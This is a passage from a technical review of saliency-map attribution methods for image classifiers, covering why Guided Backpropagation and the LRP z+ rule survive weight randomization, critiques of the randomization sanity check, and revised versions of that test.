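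To explain why this partial picture is the same for every class, Nie and colleagues look at the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. The map for a class is a weighted sum of the maps for the neurons in this layer. If all these neurons had the same map $F(x)$, any positive combination would also look like $F(x)$, and the choice of class would make no difference. Their evidence that the maps are alike is that histograms of the incoming weights of two randomly picked neurons have nearly the same shape. This evidence is thin, because two neurons can have identical histograms and still have their large weights on different features.

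The argument about trained networks therefore depends on experiments. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues measured the distance between the maps for two random classes. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or the deconvnet, in both trained and untrained VGG-16 networks.

They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the Guided Backpropagation and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same. The stability of those two maps is the more informative result, because the network's answer had changed completely. The change in the gradient map is less informative, because Smilkov and colleagues found that gradient maps also fluctuate when a tiny change to the image leaves the classification correct.

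Nie and colleagues also tested which layers of VGG-16 affect the Guided Backpropagation map. They loaded trained weights up to a certain layer and left the rest random. As they added trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the map. Once the trained weights reached the start of the fifth and last convolutional block, loading the rest made almost no difference. They also randomized a single layer of the fully trained network. The map became blurry when that layer was the first, kept much of the background when it was in the third block, and stayed clean when it was in the fifth.

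This experiment does not fully support the paper's conclusion that Guided Backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. Which patches survive depends on what the convolutional layers have learned. A plain edge detector marks all edges, whereas Guided Backpropagation leaves out some of the background, as the paper points out. The map contains some information about the network, but almost none about how the fully connected layers choose between classes.

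### How the z+ rule merges the classes

The averaging argument does not carry over directly to the z+ rule, which divides relevance into shares instead of passing on a derivative. Sixt and colleagues analyse this rule with matrices. For a given image, each layer has a matrix $Z_l$ with one column per neuron, and the column lists the shares that the neuron gives to the neurons below it. The map is the product

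$$R=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,v$$

where $v$ holds the relevance at the top and $Z_1$ is the matrix nearest to the pixels. The matrices depend on the image, but the class appears only in $v$. Under the z+ rule no share is negative, and the product of many non-negative matrices tends towards a matrix of rank 1, which means that all its columns point in the same direction.

Suppose a network has two neurons in every layer. The first passes 0.7 and 0.3 of its relevance to the two neurons below, and the second passes 0.4 and 0.6. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and class B on the second.

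| Layers passed | Map for class A | Map for class B | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.999 |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.99999 |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the maps to 0.3 times its previous size, so after five layers only 0.0024 is left of a difference of 1. If class B started with ten times as much relevance, its map would be ten times as bright but would show the same pattern. In a matrix of rank 1, $C=c\,\gamma^{\mathsf T}$, the column $c$ fixes the pattern, and the layers above contribute only the number $\gamma^{\mathsf T}v$. Randomizing the last layer can change only the size and sign of this number.

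The proof follows the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Let $s_n$ be the cosine of this angle after $n$ matrices, and scale the columns $v_i$ of the product to length 1. The next matrix forms new columns as sums of the old ones with non-negative weights. If $a$ and $b$ are the weights of the two new columns that are furthest apart, then

$$s_{n+1}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_ib_j\,(v_i\cdot v_j)}{\big\lVert\sum_i a_iv_i\big\rVert\,\big\lVert\sum_j b_jv_j\big\rVert}\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_ib_j\,(v_i\cdot v_j)}{\sum_i a_i\,\sum_j b_j}\;\ge\;s_n$$

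The first inequality holds because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. The second holds because no pair of old columns has a cosine below $s_n$. So $s_n$ never decreases, and since it cannot exceed 1, it approaches a limit. Sixt and colleagues then show that this limit cannot be below 1, because $s_n$ would then keep growing by a fixed factor.

The theorem requires the matrices to be bounded in size and to converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Two neurons that share no inputs have columns at right angles, so their maps need not become alike. A real network also has a fixed number of layers, so it never reaches the limit. But the inequality holds at every step, so a layer that uses the z+ rule cannot widen the largest angle between the maps.

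Convolutional layers only partly meet the conditions. A 1 × 1 filter does not mix neighbouring positions, so the maps merge separately at each position and the upper layers can still make one region brighter than another. 3 × 3 filters overlap and spread the merging across the image, though more slowly than a fully connected layer would. In ResNet-50 the last feature maps are only 7 × 7, so a few 3 × 3 filters in a row can connect all their positions.

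Sixt and colleagues estimated how fast the patterns merge by multiplying random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. When the matrices were non-negative, their product approached rank 1 exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications its columns were identical to within rounding error. The simulation treated every filter as 1 × 1, so the estimate applies to a single position, not to a whole image.

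### Measuring the collapse in trained networks

To test how closely real networks approach rank 1, Sixt and colleagues introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, sent both down through the trained network, and computed the cosine between them at each layer. If the collapse is complete, both vectors end up pointing in the same direction and the cosine is 1. They used the same 200 images as in their randomization tests, with five random vectors for each image. In convolutional layers, they computed the cosine separately at each position and reported the median.

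LRP-0 and DeepLIFT were the only methods that did not converge. All the others reached a cosine of at least 0.99, although LRP-αβ with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$ converged less strongly on VGG-16. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge. Its median cosine was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network.

LRP-0 is an exception because it equals Gradient × Input in these networks, as *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) also proves. Its matrices contain negative shares, so the inequality above does not hold for them.

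Gu, Yang and Tresp had earlier offered another explanation in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). They used the z+ rule with the bounded-input rule at the pixels and found nearly identical maps for different classes on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They argued that the active ReLUs and the positions of the pooling maxima in the forward pass determine which neurons can receive relevance, and that this pattern is the same for every class. But the gradient uses the same pattern, and its maps do change with the class. The shared pattern can explain why maps for one image have something in common, but not why the z+ rule does so much worse than LRP-0. Sixt and colleagues also reject the explanation.

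### Why negative relevance helps

A layer with negative shares can make two maps less similar. For example, a layer with the columns (1.4, −0.4) and (−0.4, 1.4) turns the maps (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), from the first row of the table, into (0.86, 0.14) and (0.32, 0.68). Each column still adds up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same. The cosine between the maps drops from 0.84 to 0.57, which could not happen if all the layer's shares were non-negative.

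DeepLIFT depends on the same effect. It keeps positive relevance $R^+$ and negative relevance $R^-$ separate, but lets each feed into the other. Leaving aside a factor that depends on whether an input rose or fell relative to the reference image, its rule for positive relevance in a linear layer is

$$R^+_{\text{below}}=(W^+)^{\mathsf T}R^+ +(W^-)^{\mathsf T}R^-$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain the positive and negative weights. Evidence against a neuron that itself lowers the score thus turns into evidence in favour. Sixt and colleagues tested this by removing the exchange, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. This left two separate chains. The theory predicts that both collapse, and the altered DeepLIFT did converge, as fast as the z+ rule. This is the strongest evidence for the rank-1 account, because the researchers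 changed only the suspected cause.

However, LRP-α2β1 also converged, so having some negative shares is not enough to prevent convergence. In simulations with random matrices whose negative entries were multiplied by $\beta$, the product still converged for values below about 4, so Sixt and colleagues included $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$ in their tests. Removing negative terms makes the maps clean but insensitive to the class, so raising $\beta$ makes them more sensitive to the class but less clean.

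The theorem does not cover Guided Backpropagation. Its weights can be negative, and it adds signals up before deleting the negative results, so its backward pass is not a fixed chain of matrices. Sixt and colleagues regard Guided Backpropagation's failure as a different one and refer to the image-recovery theory to explain it. They also could not prove that PatternAttribution must collapse, although it did in their measurements.

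### Input alignment

Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule produce such similar maps that having a separate theory for each is unsatisfying. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes a common explanation. It defines a negative filtering rule as any backward rule that sets some terms of the gradient computation to zero and thereby increases the inner product between the signal and the activations of the layer it reaches. Guided Backpropagation does this by deleting neurons with a negative signal, and the z+ rule does it by deleting negative weights. RectGrad and Deep Taylor Decomposition also meet the definition.

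Their measure of alignment is the cosine between the map and the image. For the small network with two pixels and the image (2, 1), it gives these values:

| Method | Alignment, logit A | Alignment, logit B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| z+ rule, before multiplying by the pixels | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The last step of the z+ rule multiplies the result by the pixel values, which would raise the alignment by itself. The values in the table exclude this step, so the high ones come from the filtering.

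Zheng and colleagues first prove a more general version of the image-recovery result. In a network with one hidden layer and many neurons, any negative filtering rule approximately returns the image if the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction. The weights need not be normally distributed.

Deeper networks need a second theorem because, after one filtered layer, the signal is correlated with the activations, so multiplying their separate averages is no longer valid. The second theorem uses this correlation and assumes that a layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and equal in length. Under these conditions, a signal that matches the layer's activations produces a map closer to the layer's input than a signal with independent random entries does. Alignment in one layer therefore improves alignment in the next, down to the pixels.

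This would explain why the maps survive randomization. A random upper layer still has active neurons, and filtering still aligns the signal with them, so the lower layers receive much the same kind of signal as before. The argument is compatible with the collapse to rank 1. The matrix theorem shows that the maps for different classes become the same, and the alignment argument adds that this common map looks like the input.

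Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on VGG-16 with ImageNet images. They started with the ordinary gradient and replaced its rule with a filtering rule in more and more layers, from the top down. Alignment with the input rose steadily for Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule, and was clearly higher in the network with random weights than in the trained one. The assumptions of the second theorem explain part of this gap, since the weight vectors were nearly at right angles in the random network but were more similar to each other, and varied more in length, in the trained one. The theory therefore fits random networks better than the trained networks that people want to explain.

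Zheng and colleagues also compared three distributions of random weights. Normally distributed weights and weights drawn uniformly from a ring gave about the same alignment, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did worse. They say this contradicts the earlier theory by Nie and colleagues, which they take to predict that normal weights do better than both alternatives. That claim is too strong. Nie and colleagues assumed normal weights to prove recovery, but this does not imply that recovery needs them. The result shows that the newer theorem covers more cases.

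Another claim is that the maps show which information from the image the network uses, not how much each pixel mattered. To support it, Zheng and colleagues fed Guided Backpropagation maps back into a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 in place of the original images. The evidence for the predicted class stayed about the same for some images and changed greatly for others, and the classifier made more errors on the images in the second group. This correlation with accuracy suggests that the maps contain something relevant to the decision, but it does not show that they separate one class from another.

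### Removing weights instead of randomizing them

The alignment theory seems to differ from the rank-1 account in predicting that a change to the upper layers should alter the map if it destroys the alignment. Under the rank-1 account, no change to the upper layers should matter, because the lower layers have already merged all signals into one direction. Randomization can't decide between them, because both theories predict that the map will stay the same.

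Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero. In the fully connected layers, they kept the connections from only 0.25 per cent of the input neurons. In the convolutional layers, they kept only the first row and column of each filter, which is five of the nine weights in a 3 × 3 filter. The maps lost much of their content, although they had changed little when the researchers gave the same layers random weights. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the methods are not inherently insensitive to the upper layers, and that randomization is a special kind of change that leaves the alignment intact.

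This refutes the strongest form of the rank-1 account, in which changes to the upper layers cannot matter. It is weaker evidence against what Sixt and colleagues claim. In their analysis, the maps merge quickly at each position but more slowly across the image, so the upper layers can still determine which regions are bright. The first fully connected layer of VGG-16 has 25,088 inputs. If only 0.25 per cent of them remain, relevance enters the convolutional layers through about 63 neurons, and whole regions may receive none. Setting weights to zero also tends to leave columns that are empty or at right angles, which the theorem excludes. Random weights spread relevance over all positions and cause neither problem.

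The result comes from a preprint and consists of example images, without a measured similarity. A more decisive test would compare the pattern before and after the removal, within regions that still receive relevance. The rank-1 account predicts that the pattern stays the same, while the alignment theory predicts that it changes.

### Composite LRP as a remedy

If long chains of z+ layers cause the problem, an obvious remedy is to shorten them, as composite LRP does by using LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. Sarpong and Commey describe composites as more faithful in practice than any single rule. That may well be true, but faithfulness in this sense is not the same as sensitivity to the class.

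Sixt and colleagues applied their convergence measure to composites with $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=2$. On VGG-16, the random vectors did not align in the fully connected layers but began to align as soon as they reached the convolutional layers, where the composites use LRP-αβ. This explains why randomizing the weights had mostly changed the brightness of these maps.

The composite failed on ResNet-50 partly because this network averages each of its last feature maps into a single number before the fully connected layer. Every position in those maps therefore receives the same gradient vector in the backward pass. As a result, the class has little influence on where relevance goes, and the small 7 × 7 grid lets the convolutional layers merge what is left.

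### Contrastive methods

Another remedy is to subtract the map for everything else from the map for the class in question. Gu and colleagues call this Contrastive LRP:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}}=\max(0,\;R-R_{\text{dual}})$$

The dual map $R_{\text{dual}}$ explains the opposite of the class, for example "not zebra". It has two versions. CLRP1 spreads the zebra's score evenly over all the other classes and propagates it from there. CLRP2 keeps the zebra logit but reverses the sign of its incoming weights. Subtracting the dual map from the zebra map cancels the parts they share, such as strong edges.

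In photographs containing both zebras and elephants, ordinary LRP marked both animals whichever class it explained, while the contrastive maps separated them. Gu and colleagues also applied CLRP2 to eight neurons in the first fully connected layer, using a photograph of a toyshop. Ordinary LRP gave eight nearly identical maps, but CLRP2 linked the neurons to different toys, such as a lion and a gorilla. When the researchers covered the patch that CLRP2 had picked for a neuron, that neuron's activation often fell the most. The differences between the maps therefore contain information about individual neurons.

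They then ran a larger test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they found the highest point of the map for the correct class, replaced a 9 × 9 pixel patch there with average values from the dataset, and recorded how much the activation for that class fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
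| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The contrast improved LRP by up to 29 per cent on AlexNet but by only about 5 per cent on VGG-16, where Guided Backpropagation did best. But this test can't measure class sensitivity well, because most ImageNet photographs show only one main object.

Sixt and colleagues accept that contrastive methods make the maps more sensitive to the class, but find that the underlying collapse remains. For example, in the network with two neurons per layer, subtracting the map for B from the map for A after five layers leaves (0.0024, −0.0024), and setting the negative value to zero leaves (0.0024, 0). A program that rescales this to full brightness will display a clear map of the first pixel, even though the remaining value is less than 1 per cent of the relevance. The remainder shrinks with every additional layer until rounding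 errors dominate it.

Contrastive Excitation Backprop subtracts at the top of the network, in the last fully connected layer. There it computes the z+ shares twice, once with the actual weights and once with their signs reversed, and passes on the difference. The lower layers use the ordinary z+ rule. Because that rule is linear in the relevance it receives, subtracting before or after the lower layers gives the same result up to scaling, so this method is close to CLRP2. Sixt and colleagues again found that the maps were more sensitive to the class but that the convergence remained. They expect the maps to become insensitive again in a network with more fully connected layers.

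A contrast also arises without any special rule if the backward pass starts from the softmax probability $p_c$ instead of the logit. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) considers the main value of the method it examines to lie in this result. For the gradient, the derivative of the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x}=p_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}-\sum_k p_k\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

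which subtracts the average gradient of all classes, weighted by their probabilities. In the network with two pixels, both classes have a probability of 0.5, and the map for A changes from (0, 3) to (−0.75, 1.5). It now shows that pixel 1 counts against A in the comparison with B, which the logit's gradient of zero did not reveal. The review also warns that the original paper judged its maps by the class probability, a measure on which a method built around that probability could be expected to do well.

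*CASE* (2025) applies the contrast to class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, instead of to LRP. It subtracts the gradient components that a class shares with the classes the network often confuses it with. The researchers measured how much the highest-scoring features overlap between maps of the same image for different classes. They report better class sensitivity than the other methods they tried, with similar faithfulness in most settings. Since these maps rely on the true gradient in the top layers, the contrast does not have to survive a long chain of non-negative matrices.

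## Theory and experiments that put the fault in the test

Binder and colleagues question the randomization test itself, whereas the theories so far accept its results and look for the cause in the backward rules. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP beat the gradient methods when the highlighted regions were blurred, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Guided Backpropagation and LRP ignore the model. They argue that gradient maps can seem to respond to randomization just because they are noisy, and that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of it unchanged.

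### Why noise scores well

Their first theorem concerns the part of SSIM that compares the patterns of two patches. If the expected covariance between two maps is not negative, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and it is then at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

Suppose both patches have a variance of 0.05 and $C_2$ is 0.0009. If the patches are unrelated, the bound is 0.009. If they have equal means and a correlation of 0.8, their covariance is 0.04 and the SSIM is 0.80. A method that returned fresh random noise for every network would therefore get nearly the best possible score, although its maps would contain no information about any network.

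Real maps mix pattern and noise. Suppose half of a map's variance comes from a pattern that randomization leaves unchanged, and the other half from noise that differs each time. The covariance is then 0.025 and the SSIM is about 0.50. A noise-free map whose pattern had changed, to a correlation of 0.5 with the original, would get the same score. Binder and colleagues conclude that the score mixes the effect of randomization with the amount of noise, so it is unsafe to use it to compare two methods.

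Other similarity measures have the same weakness, and the supplement proves similar theorems for the rank correlation and the mean squared difference. A remark there wrongly claims that the covariance of the ranks is non-negative exactly when the covariance of the values is. The maps (1, 2, 3, 10) and (4, 2, 1, 3) have a positive covariance but a rank correlation of −0.4. The theorem on ranks still holds if we assume directly that the covariance of the ranks is non-negative.

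Randomization can also make the gradients noisier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, which compares the change in output that a map predicts with the actual change when the input is perturbed. For Integrated Gradients without multiplication by the input, infidelity rose from 0.0001 in the trained Inception network to about 17,900 partway through the cascading randomization. Infidelity also grows with the size of the network's outputs, so noisier gradients may not explain the whole increase.

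The noise argument casts more doubt on the gradient methods' good scores than on the other methods' bad scores. The same image and weights always produce the same Gradient map, so if the map changes after the weights are randomized, it depends on the weights, even if a person can't learn anything from the change. A lack of noise also doesn't make two different patterns look alike. When Sixt and colleagues found an SSIM near 1 between z+ maps for two classes, the patterns themselves were nearly the same.

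In the published version of the paper, Binder and colleagues add a warning that researchers who tune an attribution method's parameters while measuring its randomization score may end up choosing the noisier settings.

### Pixels that the lower layers ignore

The second argument is about the cascade itself. At any step before the last, the network consists of trained lower layers $\phi$ and random upper layers $g$ with weights $\theta_R$:

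$$f(x,\theta_R)=g(\phi(x),\theta_R)$$

If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, then $f$ does not depend on it either, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful method should therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization. For example, if the small network had a third pixel with a weight of 0 to every hidden neuron, no choice of top-layer weights could make that pixel affect the output.

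Patches that are blank in both maps have an SSIM of 1, which raises the lowest similarity that a faithful method can reach. If 30 per cent of the patches are blank in both maps and the rest are unrelated, the average SSIM is about 0.3. A method could score lower only by placing noise in areas that the network ignores.

Binder and colleagues illustrated this with VGG-16. They kept the layers up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five seeds, and computed LRP maps for three photographs, explaining the logits "tench" (a fish), "golf ball" and "church". They used a composite with the bounded-input rule at the pixels, LRP-γ in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected ones. The outline of the fish, the contours of the fingers holding it, the flagstick and the ball stood out both before and after randomization, while the lake, the grass and the skin stayed mostly blank. A map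 that explained the total activation at layer 12, without any upper layers, showed a similar pattern.

The critics and the inventors of the test disagree less here than they may seem to. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an early version of the sanity-check study, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) conjectured that low-level features dominate the maps and that a network's architecture strongly shapes those features even before training. They considered the resemblance a shortcoming of the explanations, whereas Binder and colleagues consider part of it correct behaviour.

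It is unclear how much of the resemblance is correct, because the experiment used three photographs and no threshold was measured. The argument also applies only to the blank areas. Where $\phi$ does respond, new upper layers can change how much each feature counts and whether it counts for or against the class, and a faithful map should show those changes.

### Skip connections

In residual networks, part of the signal bypasses the randomized weights. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution in the last block of ResNet-34 and plotted all 1,000 logits before and after. The two sets of logits were clearly correlated, so the model's outputs had not become random.

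They then used LRP to separate the relevance that went through the skip connection from the relevance that went through the block's weights. Randomization strongly changed the relevance through the weights, but this was the weaker of the two parts. The relevance through the skip connection hardly changed, and neither did the map as a whole.

The general argument treats the layers above the block as approximately linear. The logit then splits into a part $A$ that depends on the random weights and a part $B$ that does not. If the attribution method $\mathcal E$ is linear as well, its map splits in the same way:

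$$\hat f(x;\theta_R)=A(x;\theta_R)+B(x),\qquad \mathcal E\{\hat f\}=\mathcal E\{A\}+\mathcal E\{B\}$$

Suppose the skip connection contributes (4, 2) to a two-pixel map and the weighted path contributes (1, −1), for a total of (5, 1). If randomization reverses the weighted part to (−1, 1), the total becomes (3, 3). The cosine similarity between the two totals is still 0.83, even though the part that depends on the weights has been reversed.

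This is a good reason not to expect a large change when a single block is randomized. It does not apply to the usual cascade, which starts at the final fully connected layer. No skip connection in a ResNet bypasses that layer, so randomizing it scrambles every logit and leaves no constant part $B$. VGG-16 has no skip connections, and Guided Backpropagation fails there too.

### Strong activations

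The third argument applies to any ReLU network. A random neuron receives both strong and weak activations from the trained layers below, and Binder and colleagues show that the strong ones usually dominate its input.

Let $X_L$ be a group of large activations and $X_S$ a group of small ones, with every member of $X_L$ at least $K$ times as large as any member of $X_S$. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. The two groups then contribute the sums

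$$L=\sum_{x_l\in X_L}w_lx_l,\qquad S=\sum_{x_s\in X_S}w_sx_s$$

Both sums are normally distributed around 0, so the ratio $S/L$ follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails. Its width is at most $\gamma/K$, where $\gamma=\sqrt{|X_S|/|X_L|}$ depends on the number of activations in each group. This gives

$$P\left(\frac{S}{L}\ge 1\right)\le\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma}$$

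For groups of equal size and $K=5$, the right-hand side is 6.3 per cent.

The theorem as stated assigns this probability to the event $0<L\le S$, in which the large group has a positive sum and the small group matches or exceeds it. That is twice the correct value, because 6.3 per cent is the probability that $S/L$ is at least 1, which also happens when both sums are negative and $S\le L$. The two cases are equally likely, so the event in the theorem has a probability of only 3.1 per cent. The proof in the supplement assumes that $L$ is positive, and 6.3 per cent is correct under that condition.

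| Factor $K$ | Small activations per large one | Probability if $L>0$ | Probability of $0<L\le S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 14.8% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 1 | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 4 | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 25 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 1 | 1.6% | 0.8% |

These are upper limits, reached when all activations within a group are equal and the groups differ by exactly $K$. The error does not weaken the argument, because the joint event is rarer than the theorem claims. But a map can also contain strong negative relevance, so the absolute sizes of the two sums may matter more. For equal groups and $K=5$, the probability that $|S|$ is at least $|L|$ is up to 12.6 per cent.

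To see what values are realistic, Binder and colleagues collected activations from ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on 1,000 ImageNet images. They compared the top 5, 10 or 15 per cent of activations in each layer with the bottom 10 to 50 per cent and found that the probability of a weak activation outweighing a strong one was mostly low. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30 per cent of activations are exactly zero and so can never outweigh the strong ones.

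Suppose two inputs feed only one neuron, that neuron has positive relevance, and the inputs' contributions satisfy $w_ix_i\ge w_jx_j>0$. Gradient × Input and LRP-αβ then give the first input at least as much relevance in absolute value as the second. Regions with strong activations in the last trained layer should therefore dominate the map both before and after randomization.

The paper does not prove this property for Guided Backpropagation, which lacks it. For example, activations of 10 and 1 with weights of 1 and 5 contribute 10 and 5, but Guided Backpropagation sends down signals in proportion to the weights, 1 and 5, which reverses the order. So the proof does not cover one of the two methods whose failure it should help to explain.

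Gradient × Input has the property, yet its signed maps lose nearly all their rank correlation with the originals once the top layers are randomized. The theorem concerns the size of the contributions, not their sign. A random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so a strongly active region can switch from supporting the class to opposing it. Dominance by strong activations can therefore explain why a map keeps its outline, but not why it keeps its signs.

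### Maps from the weakest activations

Zheng and colleagues tested the role of strong activations in a trained VGG-16. For Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule, they started the backward pass from either the strongest 10 per cent of a layer's activations or the weakest 10 per cent of its nonzero activations. They then measured the cosine similarity between each map and the image.

When Zheng and colleagues started in the lower layers, the strong and weak activations gave clearly different maps. The difference shrank as the starting layer moved up and vanished in the higher layers, where both kinds of map also converged to the ordinary map. They conclude that insensitivity to the weights is unrelated to the size of the activations.

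The result contradicts the claim that strong activations in the last trained layer determine which regions dominate the map, at least when that layer is high in the network. The map came out the same without those activations. This also counts against the methods, because if the strongest and weakest neurons of a layer lead to the same map, a user cannot tell from the map which of them drove the prediction.

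But the experiment does not refute the theorem, which describes the forward pass and does not depend on any attribution method. The experiment also removes the strong activations from only one layer. A signal that starts from weak neurons high in the network still passes through all the layers below, where the z+ rule gives strong activations larger shares, so those activations could still shape the map. Ruling this out would require equalizing or removing the strong activations in every layer of the backward pass.

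### Discarded signs

In *A Note about* (2018), their reply to the early version of the sanity-check study, Sundararajan and Taly pointed out that Integrated Gradients passes the cascade if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. They repeated the cascade for Integrated Gradients on MNIST and printed the sum of the raw scores under each map. By completeness, this sum is approximately the image's logit minus a black image's logit. If randomization lowers that difference from 8 to −3, the sum must also fall from 8 to −3, even if a picture of the absolute values still shows the same digit.

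Adebayo and colleagues addressed the objection in the final version of their study. But keeping the signs makes little difference for the z+ rule. Leaving biases aside, the sum of a z+ map also changes with the logit, but a new logit changes only the brightness or sign of the whole map, so the pattern can still be the same for different classes.

### The choice of task

A map may also stay the same because the correct map is the same for the trained and random networks. An MNIST image contains little besides the digit for a network to respond to, so a correct map could highlight the digit whether the network is trained or random. Yona and Greenfeld raise this problem in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) and suspect that it also affects ImageNet photographs, which mostly show a single centred object.

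They describe it as confounding, in which a common cause distorts the relation between two other things. The task determines what the trained model learns, and it also determines which images the experimenter uses. To isolate the effect of the model on the map, they average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the map for image $x$ and model $M$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained model. The original test is the special case that includes only natural tasks, such as recognizing digits.

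Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained model should look somewhere different from an untrained one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete. For intact digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps differed visibly from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had learned to classify.
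- They placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. After they had fine-tuned ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, to 77 per cent accuracy, the maps marked only the relevant picture. Maps from a random network, or from the same network before fine-tuning, marked both.

Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well in the tasks with two objects. This shows that Guided Backpropagation maps can reflect what a network has learned and even point to the right object, which contradicts the strong claim that they are independent of the model.

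However, the evidence is a small set of example maps without similarity scores. The compared networks also differ in their lower layers, to which Guided Backpropagation is known to be sensitive, so these tasks do not test whether it ignores the last layer. One could test this by training one set of lower layers on both tasks at once, with separate final layers for digits and shapes. If the maps for the two outputs still marked different objects, the task objection would be much stronger.

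### Smoothing the maps before comparing them

Other researchers have tried to repair the test. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023), a workshop paper, proposed two new versions, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) reported them in full. Weber and Lapuschkin, who were on the team, had also worked on the critique with Binder.

Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for model parameter randomization test) removes noise from the maps before comparing them:

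1. Make $N$ copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Compute a map for every copy with the trained network and average the maps.
3. Do the same with the partly randomized network.
4. Measure the similarity of the two averages.

Hedström and colleagues recommend $N=50$, beyond which the results changed little. They also randomize from the bottom up, starting with the layers nearest the pixels, so that trained lower layers can't preserve parts of the map.

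On ImageNet, smoothing made the gradient methods look considerably worse. It raised SSIM strongly for SmoothGrad and the absolute gradient, but hardly at all for Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule. The noise theorem predicts a difference in this direction.

The small size of the effect is less favourable to the theorem. Smoothing reduced the largest SSIM gap between any two methods by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging 50 maps leaves some noise, and these figures are for the two most different methods, not specifically for Guided Backpropagation and the gradient. Even so, noise that smoothing can remove explains only a small part of the difference.

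Smoothing also has conceptual drawbacks. Users normally see the noisy map, so a score for the smoothed one may not describe what they get. Smoothing in the test also makes the plain gradient nearly the same method as SmoothGrad.

### Comparing complexity instead of similarity

Efficient MPRT does not compare the maps pixel by pixel at all. It measures how complex each map is:

1. Compute a map with the trained network, sort its values into $B$ bins, and let $p_i$ be the share of pixels in bin $i$.
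2. Calculate the entropy $\xi=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is highest when all bins are equally full.
3. Randomize the whole network and calculate the entropy of the new map.
4. Report the relative increase, $(\xi_{\text{random}}-\xi_{\text{trained}})/\xi_{\text{trained}}$.

Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network has less to explain, so a faithful map should become more disordered when the network is randomized. Suppose the trained network's map has 70 per cent of its pixels in one of four bins and 10 per cent in each of the others. Its entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.94. If randomization spreads the pixels evenly, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is 0.47.

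They tested ten methods, plus one that assigns random scores, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a small network on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was best in every setting, and the rankings often differed greatly from those under the original test. Guided Backpropagation moved above Gradient and SmoothGrad. Random scores ranked lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them.

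| | Smooth MPRT, ImageNet | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods | SSIM rises strongly with smoothing, so they lose ground | Gradient and SmoothGrad below Guided Backpropagation |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly affected | Above Gradient and SmoothGrad |
| LRP | z+ rule hardly affected | No consistent position; LRP-ε sometimes below random scores |

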